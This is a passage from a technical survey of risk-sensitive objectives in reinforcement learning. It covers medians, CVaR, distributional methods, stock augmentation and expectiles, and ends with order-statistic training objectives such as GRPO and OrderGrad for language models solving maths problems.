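Researchers who compare learning algorithms face the same choice of statistic, because training is random too. Suppose one algorithm finds a policy worth 100 in 60% of training runs and one worth 0 in the rest, while another always finds a policy worth 70. The second has the higher mean (70 against 60), but the first has the higher median (100 against 70). A team that trains the first algorithm five times and can tell which policy is best has a 99% chance of getting one worth 100, while a team that can train it only once has a 40% chance of getting one worth 0.

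A benchmark contains many tasks, so its results also have to be summarised across tasks. The next table shows three algorithms' scores on eight tasks, with one score per algorithm per task, where 1 is human performance.

| Algorithm | Scores on eight tasks | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 20 | 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.75 |
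| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A has the best mean because of one task, and B has the best median although it fails completely on three. C has the best interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended calculating the interquartile mean from the pooled scores of all tasks and training runs. They also criticised the habit of comparing single figures from a few training runs without any measure of uncertainty.

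The interquartile mean is the average of the quantiles from level 0.25 to level 0.75, so it uses more of the data than the median and less than the mean. For normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 9% larger than that of the mean, compared with 25% for the median. But it excludes any failure that affects less than a quarter of the scores. The hidden loss, which returns −50 in a tenth of runs and otherwise 11, has an interquartile mean of 11, higher than 10 for the safe policy and 9 for the long shot. The interquartile mean therefore works well for comparing typical performance from limited data, but poorly for assessing safety.

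Scores on different tasks may also have no common scale. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) replaces each score with its percentile among another algorithm's scores on the same task. It weights the tasks and comparisons by solving a game in which an opponent tries to make the chosen algorithm score badly. Percentiles don't change under an increasing rescaling of a task's scores, so the measure doesn't depend on their units. Ties aside, an algorithm's average percentile against a rival is its chance of beating the rival in a random pair of runs, so it doesn't measure how badly the algorithm does when it loses.

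A trained policy can earn different returns from one execution to the next. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, call a policy reproducible if its returns vary little, and object that the mean doesn't measure this. They recommend scoring a policy by its mean return minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and letting the user choose the multiple. This makes the trade-off between high and reproducible returns explicit but, like a variance penalty, it also penalises unusually high returns.

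Papers in 2025 still summarised repeated runs in different ways. Santos and colleagues reported means over ten runs, with 90% confidence intervals for their planner. Chouaki and colleagues plotted medians over 11 training runs for their main comparison, with bands from the fourth to the sixth decile, which cover only the middle fifth of the runs. For the five utility functions, they reported the best of five repetitions. Readers can't tell how often training fails from a median with such a narrow band, or from a maximum.

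## Learning the whole distribution of returns, from 2017

Distributional reinforcement learning trains agents to predict the whole distribution of returns after each action, from which they could compute any statistic of the return. Its modern form dates from 2017, when Bellemare, Dabney and Munos reported that distributional agents could outperform ordinary ones. Most of these agents, however, use the predicted distribution only to compute its mean.

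### A Bellman equation for distributions

Let Z(s, a) be the random return after action a in state s. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ · Z(S′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. R is the random reward, S′ the random next state and A′ the action that the policy takes there.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, the agent always receives 10. In the other, it plays the long shot, which returns 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Without discounting, the return is 1 with probability 0.3, 11 with probability 0.5 and 31 with probability 0.2, so its median is 11. This median cannot be calculated from only the medians of the two next states, which are 10 and 0.

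The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the agent has to compress the distribution. Categorical methods, like the one from 2017, fix a grid of returns and learn the probability of each, while quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the returns.

### Learning quantiles from single transitions

QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues published in 2018, is a quantile version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the mean return of each action. QR-DQN instead predicts n quantiles of each action's return, at the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2n). With n = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

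Rojas and Lee (2026), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such an agent learns. To estimate the quantile at level τ from samples y, it keeps an estimate θ and updates it by

θ ← θ + η · (τ − 1{y < θ}),

where η is the step size. The estimate rises by ητ when the sample is at or above it and falls by η(1 − τ) when the sample is below. The two movements balance when a share τ of the samples is below θ, which makes θ the quantile at level τ.

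In reinforcement learning, the agent builds its samples from the observed reward r and its own predictions for the next state s′:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · (1/n) · Σⱼ [ τᵢ − 1{r + γθⱼ(s′, a*) < θᵢ} ].

Here a* is the action in s′ whose predicted quantiles have the highest average. In QR-DQN, training adjusts the network's weights to move its predictions in this direction.

For example, suppose the four estimates are 2, 6, 10 and 14, the reward is 3 and there is no discounting. In the next state, one action has predicted quantiles of −3, 2, 4 and 20, and another has 5 at every level. The first action has the higher average, 5.75 against 5, so the update uses its quantiles. Adding the reward to each gives samples of 0, 5, 7 and 23. One of the four samples is below the estimate of 2, two are below 6, and three are below both 10 and 14. With η = 0.8, the first three estimates each fall by 0.1 and the last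 rises by 0.1, giving 1.9, 5.9, 9.9 and 14.1. The update would be the same if the largest sample were 2,300 instead of 23.

A cautious agent would have preferred the certain 5. QR-DQN's predictions contain the information needed to make that choice, but it still chooses the action with the highest predicted mean return. A method can therefore learn the whole distribution of returns and still optimise only the mean. According to Rojas and Lee, many of the theoretical guarantees for learning a policy with these methods require choosing actions by their mean return.

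### Why the predictions help an agent that maximises the mean

If its predicted distributions were exact, a distributional agent that maximises the mean would make the same choices as an ordinary one, because the means of those distributions satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation. Its better performance must come from how it learns or explores.

Marthe and colleagues cite several possible reasons from other research for the success of distributional methods. Predicting a distribution can make learning more stable and robust, especially with neural networks, and can lead to deeper exploration. Some agents that choose actions by a distorted mean, such as CVaR, get a higher mean return or learn faster, perhaps because the distortion makes them explore differently. These explanations are plausible but partial, and Marthe and colleagues leave the question to further research.

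Compressing the distribution can also lead the agent to a worse choice. The hidden loss returns 11 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise, so its mean is 4.9. With four quantiles, the lowest level is 0.125, so the agent predicts 11 at every level. It therefore computes a mean of 11 and prefers the hidden loss to a certain 10. In general, n quantiles miss any loss with a probability below 1/(2n), however large the loss. Categorical methods preserve the mean as long as the grid covers all possible returns.

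Rojas and Lee extend quantile learning to endless runs in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. They learn the long-run distribution of the reward in a single step, because its mean is that average. The agent updates its quantiles with each observed reward, uses their average as its estimate of the average reward, and feeds that estimate into a form of Q-learning. It still chooses actions by their mean value. Rojas and Lee prove that the quantile estimates converge, and they report that the method is competitive with non-distributional methods and sometimes better.

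The estimate of the average reward is exact only in the limit of many quantiles. If each step gives a reward of 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, four quantiles give an estimate of 15 instead of the true average of 12. The distribution also does not depend on the order of the rewards. An agent whose rewards alternate between 0 and 10 has the same distribution as one that receives 0 for a thousand steps and then 10 for a thousand steps.

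### Choosing the best median or CVaR at every step

Changing only QR-DQN's rule for choosing actions does not in general make it optimise the CVaR or median of the whole run, even if it always takes the action whose predicted return has the best CVaR or median.

Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, show why with a small problem adapted from Lim and Malik's (2022) study of CVaR in distributional reinforcement learning. The agent takes three actions in a row, each with a normally distributed cost. The bold action's cost has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the steady action's cost has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9.

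Suppose the agent wants to minimise CVaR at α = 0.75, the average cost over the worst three quarters of cases. For a normally distributed cost, this is the mean plus 0.424 standard deviations. At the last step, the bold action has a CVaR of 0.42 and the steady one 0.37, so the agent chooses the steady one. Working backwards with the correct distributions, it also chooses the steady action at the two earlier steps. Its total cost then has a CVaR of 0.81, whereas three bold actions would have given 0.67.

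Bold actions are better over three steps because random variations in independent costs partly cancel. The standard deviations of the three discounted costs are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which sum to 2.71, but the standard deviation of the total is only 1.57. The extra mean cost of the steady actions adds up in full, to 0.54. At the last step, there are no later costs whose variation could partly cancel that step's, so an agent that considers only future costs at that point is too cautious for the run as a whole.

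An agent that uses the median can end up with a policy that is best by neither the ordinary nor the nested median. One example extends the earlier order problem by letting the agent turn down the order at the start for a certain 3. If the agent accepts, the order falls through with probability 0.4 and otherwise offers a choice between a certain 5 and a 0.7 chance of 10.

- An agent that maximises the nested median values the order at 10 and accepts it, then takes the risky option. The median of its return is 0.
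- A distributional agent that chooses the best median at every step knows that it would take the risky option later. It correctly predicts a median of 0 for accepting the order, so it takes the 3.
- An agent that commits to accepting the order and then taking the certain 5 has a median of 5.

The distributional agent behaves like the investor who predicts what they will want later and plans around it. Its predictions are right, but it considers only plans that it would still choose at every later step.

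### Statistics that an agent can compute from the next step

An agent may not need the full distribution to evaluate a fixed policy. In 2019 Rowland and colleagues called a set of statistics Bellman closed if the agent can compute all of them from the reward and their values at the next step, whatever the environment. The mean forms such a set by itself. The second moment, E[Z²], does not, but it does together with the mean. If the reward R is independent of the later return Z′, then without discounting

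E[(R + Z′)²] = E[R²] + 2 · E[R] · E[Z′] + E[Z′²].

For two independent long shots in a row, this gives 360 + 2 × 12 × 12 + 360 = 1,008. Subtracting the squared mean, 24² = 576, leaves a variance of 432, twice that of one long shot.

As Marthe and colleagues report, the only Bellman-closed families of expected utilities without discounting consist of the means of

exp(λx), x · exp(λx), …, xᴸ · exp(λx),

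for some fixed λ and L. With λ = 0 these are the ordinary moments, and with discounting only the moments remain. Nobody has found a Bellman-closed set that contains CVaR or a quantile.

The agent can still approximate such statistics from a compressed distribution. Marthe and colleagues bound the error when the agent compresses the distribution to N quantiles at every step. Over H steps, with returns in a range of width Δ, the area between the true and approximate quantile curves is at most HΔ/(2N). The error in CVaR at level α is at most HΔ/(2Nα).

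They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, using 1,000 quantiles. The bound on the area is 2.45, about twice the actual error. The bound for CVaR at α = 0.1 is 24.5, which is of little use when the true CVaR is about 28. The measured CVaR errors were smaller, but they grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound does. No such bound holds for the median, because a small change in the distribution can make the median jump.

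### Why only linear and exponential utilities allow plain planning

Marthe and colleagues then asked which statistics an agent can optimise by working backwards. Their agent knows the environment, keeps exact return distributions, and at each state and step chooses the action whose distribution has the best value of a statistic K. They proved that if K is continuous, this works in every undiscounted environment only when K ranks distributions by their mean or by an exponential utility. Both already have their own Bellman equations, so keeping the full distribution doesn't increase the number of statistics that can be optimised this way.

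The proof begins with two conditions that K must meet. Suppose K ranks distribution A at least as high as B.

- Independence, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom. Suppose that mixing in a third distribution reverses the ranking, and that the first step leads either to a choice between A and B or to the third distribution. The agent chooses A when it gets the choice, but B would have been better for the run as a whole.
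- Translation. K must still rank A at least as high after the same constant is added to every return. Otherwise, an environment that pays that constant first and then offers the choice leads to the same mistake.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first condition and continuity mean that K ranks distributions by the mean of some function f. To use the second condition, consider a fair coin toss between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the certain return that is exactly as good. If every return rises by x, they must stay equally good:

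½ · [f(x) + f(x + h)] = f(x + φ(h)), for every x.

Differentiating with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives

¼ · f″(x) = φ″(0) · f′(x).

So f″ is a constant multiple of f′. If the constant is zero, f is a straight line, and otherwise f is an exponential, up to scaling and adding a constant.

The median is discontinuous, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the first condition already excludes it. The exponential utility also fails when returns are discounted. Without discounting, a slightly modified version of Q-learning can learn the exponential utility from experience, so even then the agent doesn't need the distribution of returns.

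### CVaR as a search over thresholds

CVaR fails the first condition, but it has a formula that turns it into a series of expected utility problems:

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[(b − G)₊] },

where (b − G)₊ is the amount by which G falls short of a threshold b, or 0 if it doesn't. To see why this is true, raise b slightly. The first term rises at rate 1 and the second subtracts at rate P(G < b)/α, so the total keeps rising until the probability of falling short reaches α. The best b is therefore the quantile at level α. At that value, 1/α times the expected shortfall is the average distance from b to the returns in the worst fraction α, so subtracting it from b leaves the average of those returns.

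For the hidden loss at α = 0.2, the best b is 11 and the expected shortfall is 0.1 × 61 = 6.1. The formula gives 11 − 6.1/0.2 = −19.5, which is the CVaR.

Choosing the policy and choosing b are both maximisations, so the agent can do them in either order. For each fixed b, it can find the policy that minimises the expected shortfall by working backwards, if it knows its reward so far. It then picks the b with the best score. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011.

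Suppose an agent's first reward is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 5 and a gamble that gives 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Its objective is to maximise CVaR at α = 0.75.

| Threshold b | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 20 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gamble | Either | 6 | 12 |
| 25 | Gamble | Certain 5 | 8.5 | 13.67 |
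| 30 | Gamble | Certain 5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 40 | Gamble | Gamble | 22 | 10.67 |

The best plan is to gamble after a bad start and take the certain 5 after a good one, which gives a CVaR of 13.67. After a first reward of 0, every outcome is among the worst three quarters of cases, so the agent should maximise its mean there, and the gamble's mean of 8 is higher than the certain 5. An agent that maximised CVaR at each step would take the certain 5 after either start, because the gamble alone has a CVaR of 4. Its total would then have a CVaR of 11.67.

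With small α, planning has to be more accurate, because an error in the expected shortfall is divided by α in the score.

Lim and Malik's agent also tracks the reward so far and uses it to choose actions. But Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that its predicted distributions depend only on the state. The reward so far affects the agent's later choices, and therefore the return that follows, so a single prediction per state cannot be right in every case.

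### Stock and the conditions on the objective

In their 2025 paper, Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise Bäuerle and Ott's idea. They add to the state a number called the stock, which starts at a value c₀ that the designer can choose and changes with each reward:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

If the target is 25, the designer sets c₀ = −25. After a reward of 20 with γ = 0.9, the stock is −5/0.9 ≈ −5.56. The agent is 5 short of the target, but a reward at the next step counts for only 0.9 as much, so it needs about 5.56 to make up the difference.

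The agent predicts the distribution of its future return for every combination of state and stock. It then chooses the action that gives the best value of K for the stock plus the future return. This amount is the initial stock plus the return of the whole run, multiplied by γ⁻ᵗ, so past rewards no longer cause a problem. Marthe and colleagues' translation condition drops out, but a form of the independence condition remains. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method works under the following conditions:

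- Indifference to mixtures. If one policy does at least as well by K as another from every starting point, it must also do at least as well when the starting point is random.
- Indifference to γ. If K ranks one distribution at least as high as another, it must still do so when all returns are multiplied by γ.
- Lipschitz continuity. A small change in the distribution can change K only by an amount proportional to it. The guarantee requires this only for endless discounted runs.

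The table applies the conditions to several objectives. Where there is a target, the initial stock is minus the target.

| Objective | Mixtures | γ below 1 | Lipschitz | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finite and endless discounted runs |
| Mean shortfall below a target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finite and endless discounted runs |
| Mean distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finite and endless discounted runs |
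| Probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | No | Finite runs |
| Mean squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No | Finite runs |
| Exponential utility | Yes | No | No | Finite runs without discounting |
| CVaR itself | No | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |
| Median | No | Yes | No | Nowhere |

CVaR fails the first condition even in simple cases. At α = 0.5, a certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, and a fair coin toss between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1. Mixing each equally with a certain 2 leaves the first CVaR at 0 but raises the second to 0.5. The median also fails the first condition, as the order example shows, and it fails the Lipschitz condition because it can jump.

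An agent can still optimise CVaR and the median indirectly. For CVaR, it minimises the mean shortfall below a threshold, an objective that meets all three conditions. For the median, it maximises the probability of exceeding a target, as in the search over targets by Gilbert and colleagues, but this objective meets only the first two. The stock therefore lets an agent optimise the median over a finite run, but the guarantee doesn't extend to endless discounted runs.

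An example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows what can go wrong there. At every step, the agent can either collect a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait and receive 0. Its objective is to maximise the probability that its discounted return is positive. Planning to collect the reward later gives the same probability as collecting it now, so the agent may wait for ever. An agent maximising the mean would collect at once, because each delay shrinks the discounted reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary or a weaker one would be enough.

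They also prove that any objective that meets the first and third conditions is an expected utility. For finite runs, an agent can optimise a slightly wider set of objectives. For example, it can look for a policy with no chance of a negative return and treat all other policies as equally bad. No expected utility ranks policies this way, but the objective is crude because it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of a loss from a 99% chance.

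For an expected utility that meets the conditions, the designer could instead build an equivalent reward for an ordinary agent, but Ávila Pires and colleagues argue that stating the objective is often easier. They cite a review by Knox and colleagues (2023) of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Under even the most risk-averse of these, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

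### Experiments with DηN

To test the method with neural networks, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din"), a version of QR-DQN that receives the stock c as an extra input. It chooses the action with the highest average of f(c + θᵢ) over its predicted quantiles θᵢ, where f is the chosen utility. They trained it with many initial stocks so that a single agent could pursue different targets.

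In a grid of 16 cells with one reward of 2 and one of −1, DηN's task was to obtain a return as close as possible to a given target. Its return averaged 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for 3 and −7.87 for −8. In a second grid with heavy discounting, it hit targets between 0.06 and 1 almost exactly by timing its visits to a rewarding cell.

For CVaR, the agent could leave the grid through a safe exit with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 3. The cells next to the risky exit gave a reward of −2 half the time. At small α the agent usually took the safe exit, and it took the risky one more often as α rose. The test is delicate because even after the penalty the risky exit yields 3 − 2 = 1 before discounting, so a cautious agent gains almost nothing by avoiding it. In some runs the agent's return was 0, a bad result at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted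 distributions. When all actions look equally good, the agent moves at random, while dividing by γ makes its negative stock more negative until no future reward can make up for it.

They also tried an optimistic CVaR, the average of the best fraction α of cases. This suits a search for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is valuable and poor ones can be discarded. The riskiest path offered three rewards of 1.5, each with probability one half, while other paths gave a guaranteed total of about 3. For α up to 0.1, DηN reached the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly one run in eight, as often as the riskiest path allows.

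The best policy for the optimistic CVaR may have to randomise. Suppose one action returns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and another always returns 50. At α = 0.5, their optimistic CVaRs are 20 and 50. If the agent takes the first action with probability 5/9, the best half of cases averages 55.6, because the few runs that return 100 replace some of those that return 50. The formula for the optimistic CVaR gives this value at a threshold where the two actions tie, but an agent that always breaks the tie the same way cannot achieve it.

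In the Atari game Pong, DηN's task was to finish with a chosen difference between its score and its opponent's, after discounting. Over 12 training runs, it averaged 1.90 for a target of 2 and −3.97 for −4, but only 2.26 for 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that its training included too few high-scoring games. They had to shorten the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because, with γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32, and one after a minute for 0.07. They also had to replace the stocks in recorded games with random ones, so that the agent could learn from each game how to pursue many targets. This is possible because the stock doesn't affect the game.

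The Pong results show that a network can learn to use the stock in a visually complex game. They provide little evidence about risk, because the agent's task was to hit a target. The evidence on CVaR comes only from small grids.

### Expectiles

Patel and colleagues propose an objective that is sensitive to the size of every return, like the mean, but can give bad returns more weight. The expectile at level q is the number e that minimises the mean of (G − e)², with weight q on returns above e and 1 − q on returns below it. It satisfies

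q · E[(G − e)₊] = (1 − q) · E[(e − G)₊].

At q = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and lower levels are more cautious. (Patel and colleagues work with costs, so their cautious levels are above 0.5.) At q = 0.1, the safe policy has an expectile of 10, the long shot 2.07 and the hidden loss −19.5. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the expectile of the hidden loss drops to about −2,495. CVaR at α = 0.1 would also drop, but unlike the expectile, it ignores any change in the better 90% of cases.

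Cautious expectiles are coherent risk measures. Among other things, this means that the risk of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate risks, which is not always true of quantiles. Expectiles are also elicitable, which means they can be found by minimising an average loss over samples, as in their definition. According to Patel and colleagues, they are the only coherent risk measures that are elicitable, so CVaR is coherent but not elicitable.

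Expectiles are also easier to estimate than quantiles when few returns fall near the quantile. Patel and colleagues prove that with m sampled runs and q below 0.5, the mean squared error is at most

((1 − q)/q)² · E[(G − e)²] / m.

The bound holds whenever the second moment is finite. At q = 0.5 it equals the variance divided by m, the usual error of a sample mean. At q = 0.1 the factor in front is 81, so very cautious levels may need many more runs.

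Expectiles are not time-consistent. In the problem with bold and steady actions, the expectile of a normally distributed cost is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as with CVaR. Patel and colleagues find that with two steps left, the agent should choose bold actions at levels below about 0.77 and steady actions at levels above it. By the same formula, the threshold is about 0.70 with one step left and 0.81 with three. At a level of 0.75, the agent would therefore plan three bold actions at the start but prefer the steady action at the last step.

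Patel and colleagues avoid this by using a policy gradient, which optimises the expectile from the start of the run. They prove that it converges to an approximate stationary point, which need not be the best policy. In several simulated robot tasks, they report higher average rewards and lower variance than with REINFORCE, CVaR or a variance penalty. REINFORCE is meant to maximise the average, so its lower average suggests that the expectile helped the agent learn, as most of the measures of spread did in HalfCheetah.

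For problems small enough to solve exactly, the stock offers another way to optimise an expectile. A policy has an expectile of at least e exactly when the mean of

q · (G − e)₊ − (1 − q) · (e − G)₊

is at least 0. For a fixed e, this is an expected utility that meets all three of Ávila Pires and colleagues' conditions, including the one for endless discounted runs. The agent can therefore set its initial stock to −e, find the policy with the highest mean, and raise or lower e until that mean is 0.

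## Training language models on order statistics of the reward, from 2024

When a language model answers a question, it is an agent whose trajectory is one response. It chooses the response token by token, but usually only the finished response gets a score, so it has no accumulated reward to track. It is also easy to sample several responses to the same prompt and rank them by score, which makes it practical to optimise a statistic of the score directly.

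### Several answers to one prompt

The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers and a program scores them, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, so apart from the effect of the division, it raises the mean score.

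Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The mean score is p, and the median is 0 for p up to one half and 1 above that. One can also sample a few answers, rank them and take the expected score at a given rank, which is an expected order statistic. The middle score of three answers is 1 when at least two are right, and the best of k is 1 when at least one is right:

expected median of three = 3p² − 2p³

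expected best of k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Both rise strictly with p, as the mean does, so on a single prompt of this type all three objectives are highest when p is as high as possible. Raising p never lowers the median, but leaves it unchanged if p stays on the same side of one half.

The objectives differ in how they spread training across many prompts. The table shows how much each objective increases per unit increase in p.

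| Objective | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median of three | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Best of four | 3.43 | 2.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Average of the best two of four | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

If training could raise p either from 0.1 to 0.3 on a hard prompt or from 0.6 to 0.8 on an easier one, the mean reward would rise by 0.2 in both cases. The expected median of three samples would rise more on the easier prompt (0.25 against 0.19), while the expected best of four would rise more on the hard one (0.42 against 0.02). The median of the reward distribution would not change in either case.

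GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. For large groups, it multiplies the mean's slope by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success on the prompt. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at both 0.05 and 0.95. So GRPO doesn't exactly maximise the mean over prompts, and comparing it with another objective is partly a comparison of two ways of weighting prompts.

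With graded scores, the best answer to a prompt can depend on the objective. The earlier sections compared a safe policy that returns 10, a long shot that returns 30 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and a hidden loss that returns 11 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise.

| Objective | Safe | Long shot | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 12 | 4.9 |
| Median | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Expected median of three | 10 | 10.56 | 9.29 |
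| Expected median of five | 10 | 9.52 | 10.48 |
| Expected best of four | 10 | 26.1 | 10.99 |

The expected median of three ranks the policies in the same order as the mean, and the opposite order to the median. It averages all the quantiles of the score, with weight 6u(1 − u) on the quantile at level u, so it gives some weight to the tails. If the rare loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the expected median of three for the hidden loss falls to −129, although its median is still 11. Larger samples concentrate the weight around the middle, and with five answers the hidden loss already comes first. Training on the median of a small sample is therefore a compromise between optimising the mean and optimising the median.

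### The OrderGrad estimator

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, derive a gradient for any expected order statistic, and for any weighted sum of them. Let R₍ⱼ₎ be the j-th smallest score among k independent answers x₁, …, xₖ, and let J be its mean. The usual policy gradient formula applies to the k answers together:

∇J = E[R₍ⱼ₎ · (∇log p(x₁) + … + ∇log p(xₖ))] = k · E[R₍ⱼ₎ · ∇log p(x₁)].

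The second step holds because the answers are interchangeable. Now fix the first answer and average over the others. If q(x) is the expected value of R₍ⱼ₎ when one of the k answers is x, then

∇J = k · E[q(x) · ∇log p(x)].

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on x leaves this mean unchanged because ∇log p(x) has mean zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise.

The model doesn't know q(x), but it can estimate it from a batch of N answers, with N larger than k. For each answer, the estimator averages R₍ⱼ₎ over all subsets of size k that contain the answer, and subtracts the average over all subsets of size k that don't. The difference is the answer's advantage aᵢ, and the gradient estimate is

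(k/N) · Σ aᵢ · ∇log p(xᵢ).

The mean of the gradient estimate is exactly ∇J, however many answers are in the batch. The estimate uses only the scores in the batch, whereas the quantile gradient for Markov decision processes also required a running estimate of a quantile that changes with the policy.

Suppose four answers score 0, 2, 3 and 10, and the objective is the median of three. The three trios that include the answer scoring 3 have medians of 2, 3 and 3, which average 8/3. The only trio without it is 0, 2 and 10, whose median is 2. The answer's advantage is the difference, 2/3. The same calculation works for the other answers and for the other ranks.

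| Objective | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three | −2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Median of three | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best of three | −2.33 | −2.33 | −2.33 | 7 |
| Mean | −5 | −2.33 | −1 | 8.33 |

The last row shows each score minus the mean of the other three, which is a leave-one-out baseline. It equals the sum of the three rows above it, because the worst, middle and best of three scores add up to their total. Training on the mean discourages the answer scoring 3, which is below the average of 4 for the other answers. Training on the median of three encourages that answer as much as it encourages the one scoring 10. If the top score were 1,000, the advantages for the median of three would stay the same, but training on the mean would give the top answer an advantage of 998 and each of the others about −330.

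There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. After sorting the batch, the chance that the m-th smallest score is the j-th smallest in a random subset of size k is

C(m − 1, j − 1) · C(N − m, k − j) / C(N, k),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. In the example, the scores 2 and 3 each have a chance of one half of being the middle one. Similar weights give the averages with and without each answer. The designer can compute them once and reuse them, and Parmas and colleagues report that the calculation takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

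In a test with a known answer, a larger k brought the gradient closer to that of the true CVaR but made its estimates noisier. Right-or-wrong scores cause a problem for middle ranks. If only one of four answers is right, every trio has a middle score of 0, so all the advantages for the median of three are zero. A model trained on the median therefore learns nothing from a lone success on a hard prompt, which is when training on the best of three reinforces a correct answer most strongly.

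### Mathematics experiments with the best answers

Researchers have mostly wanted to optimise the highest order statistics. Users often sample many answers and keep one that passes a check, and pass@k measures how well a model does in that setting. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right, averaged over problems. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, this equals the expected highest score among the k answers. As Parmas and colleagues recount, Koyamada and colleagues gave a rough estimator for training on pass@k in 2023, and several groups found better baselines in 2025, including Chen and colleagues, who called their approach pass@k training.

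Parmas and colleagues compared a version of Chen's method, which they call MaxPO, with GRPO and with their own objective, which averages the best two of four answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, with eight answers per prompt. They sampled 1,024 answers to every problem in five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500 and Minerva. The table gives pass@k in per cent, averaged over the benchmarks.

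| Training objective | Qwen3-4B: pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.0 | 47.5 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 41.5 | 77.2 |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 77.6 |
| Best of two | 40.3 | 53.1 | 78.1 | 41.9 | 55.0 | 77.9 |
| Best of four | 35.9 | 52.2 | 78.5 | 38.8 | 53.1 | 80.2 |
| Best of six | 31.9 | 50.0 | 76.8 | 33.1 | 50.7 | 79.3 |
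| Average of the best two of four | 41.5 | 55.5 | 81.0 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 79.8 |

GRPO greatly improved the 4B model's first answer, but with 16 or more attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training. Training on the best of four avoided this loss but gave a worse first answer. Averaging the best two gave the 4B model the best result in all three columns. For the 7B model, objectives that did better with few attempts mostly did worse with many.

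The models trained on the best of four were not the best at pass@4, and the 7B one did slightly worse than the 7B model trained with GRPO. This is probably partly because the evaluation used different problems and a lower sampling temperature than training, and partly because the best of four soon stops providing a signal. Once five of the eight answers to a prompt are right, every group of four contains a right one, and all the advantages are zero. The average of the best two still gives a signal at five and stops at six, while the mean stops only when all eight are right. An objective that exactly matches the final use can therefore still give a worse training signal than a smoother one.

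Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Parmas and colleagues also trained their own method with the best of two as its objective, which is the same objective MaxPO has with groups of two. The results of the two methods still differed by 1.4 points at pass@1 on the 4B model and by 1.3 points at pass@256 on the 7B model. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. GRPO's drop of 4.5 points below the base model is much larger than these differences, but the gap of 0.4 points at pass@1 between GRPO and the average of the best two is smaller.

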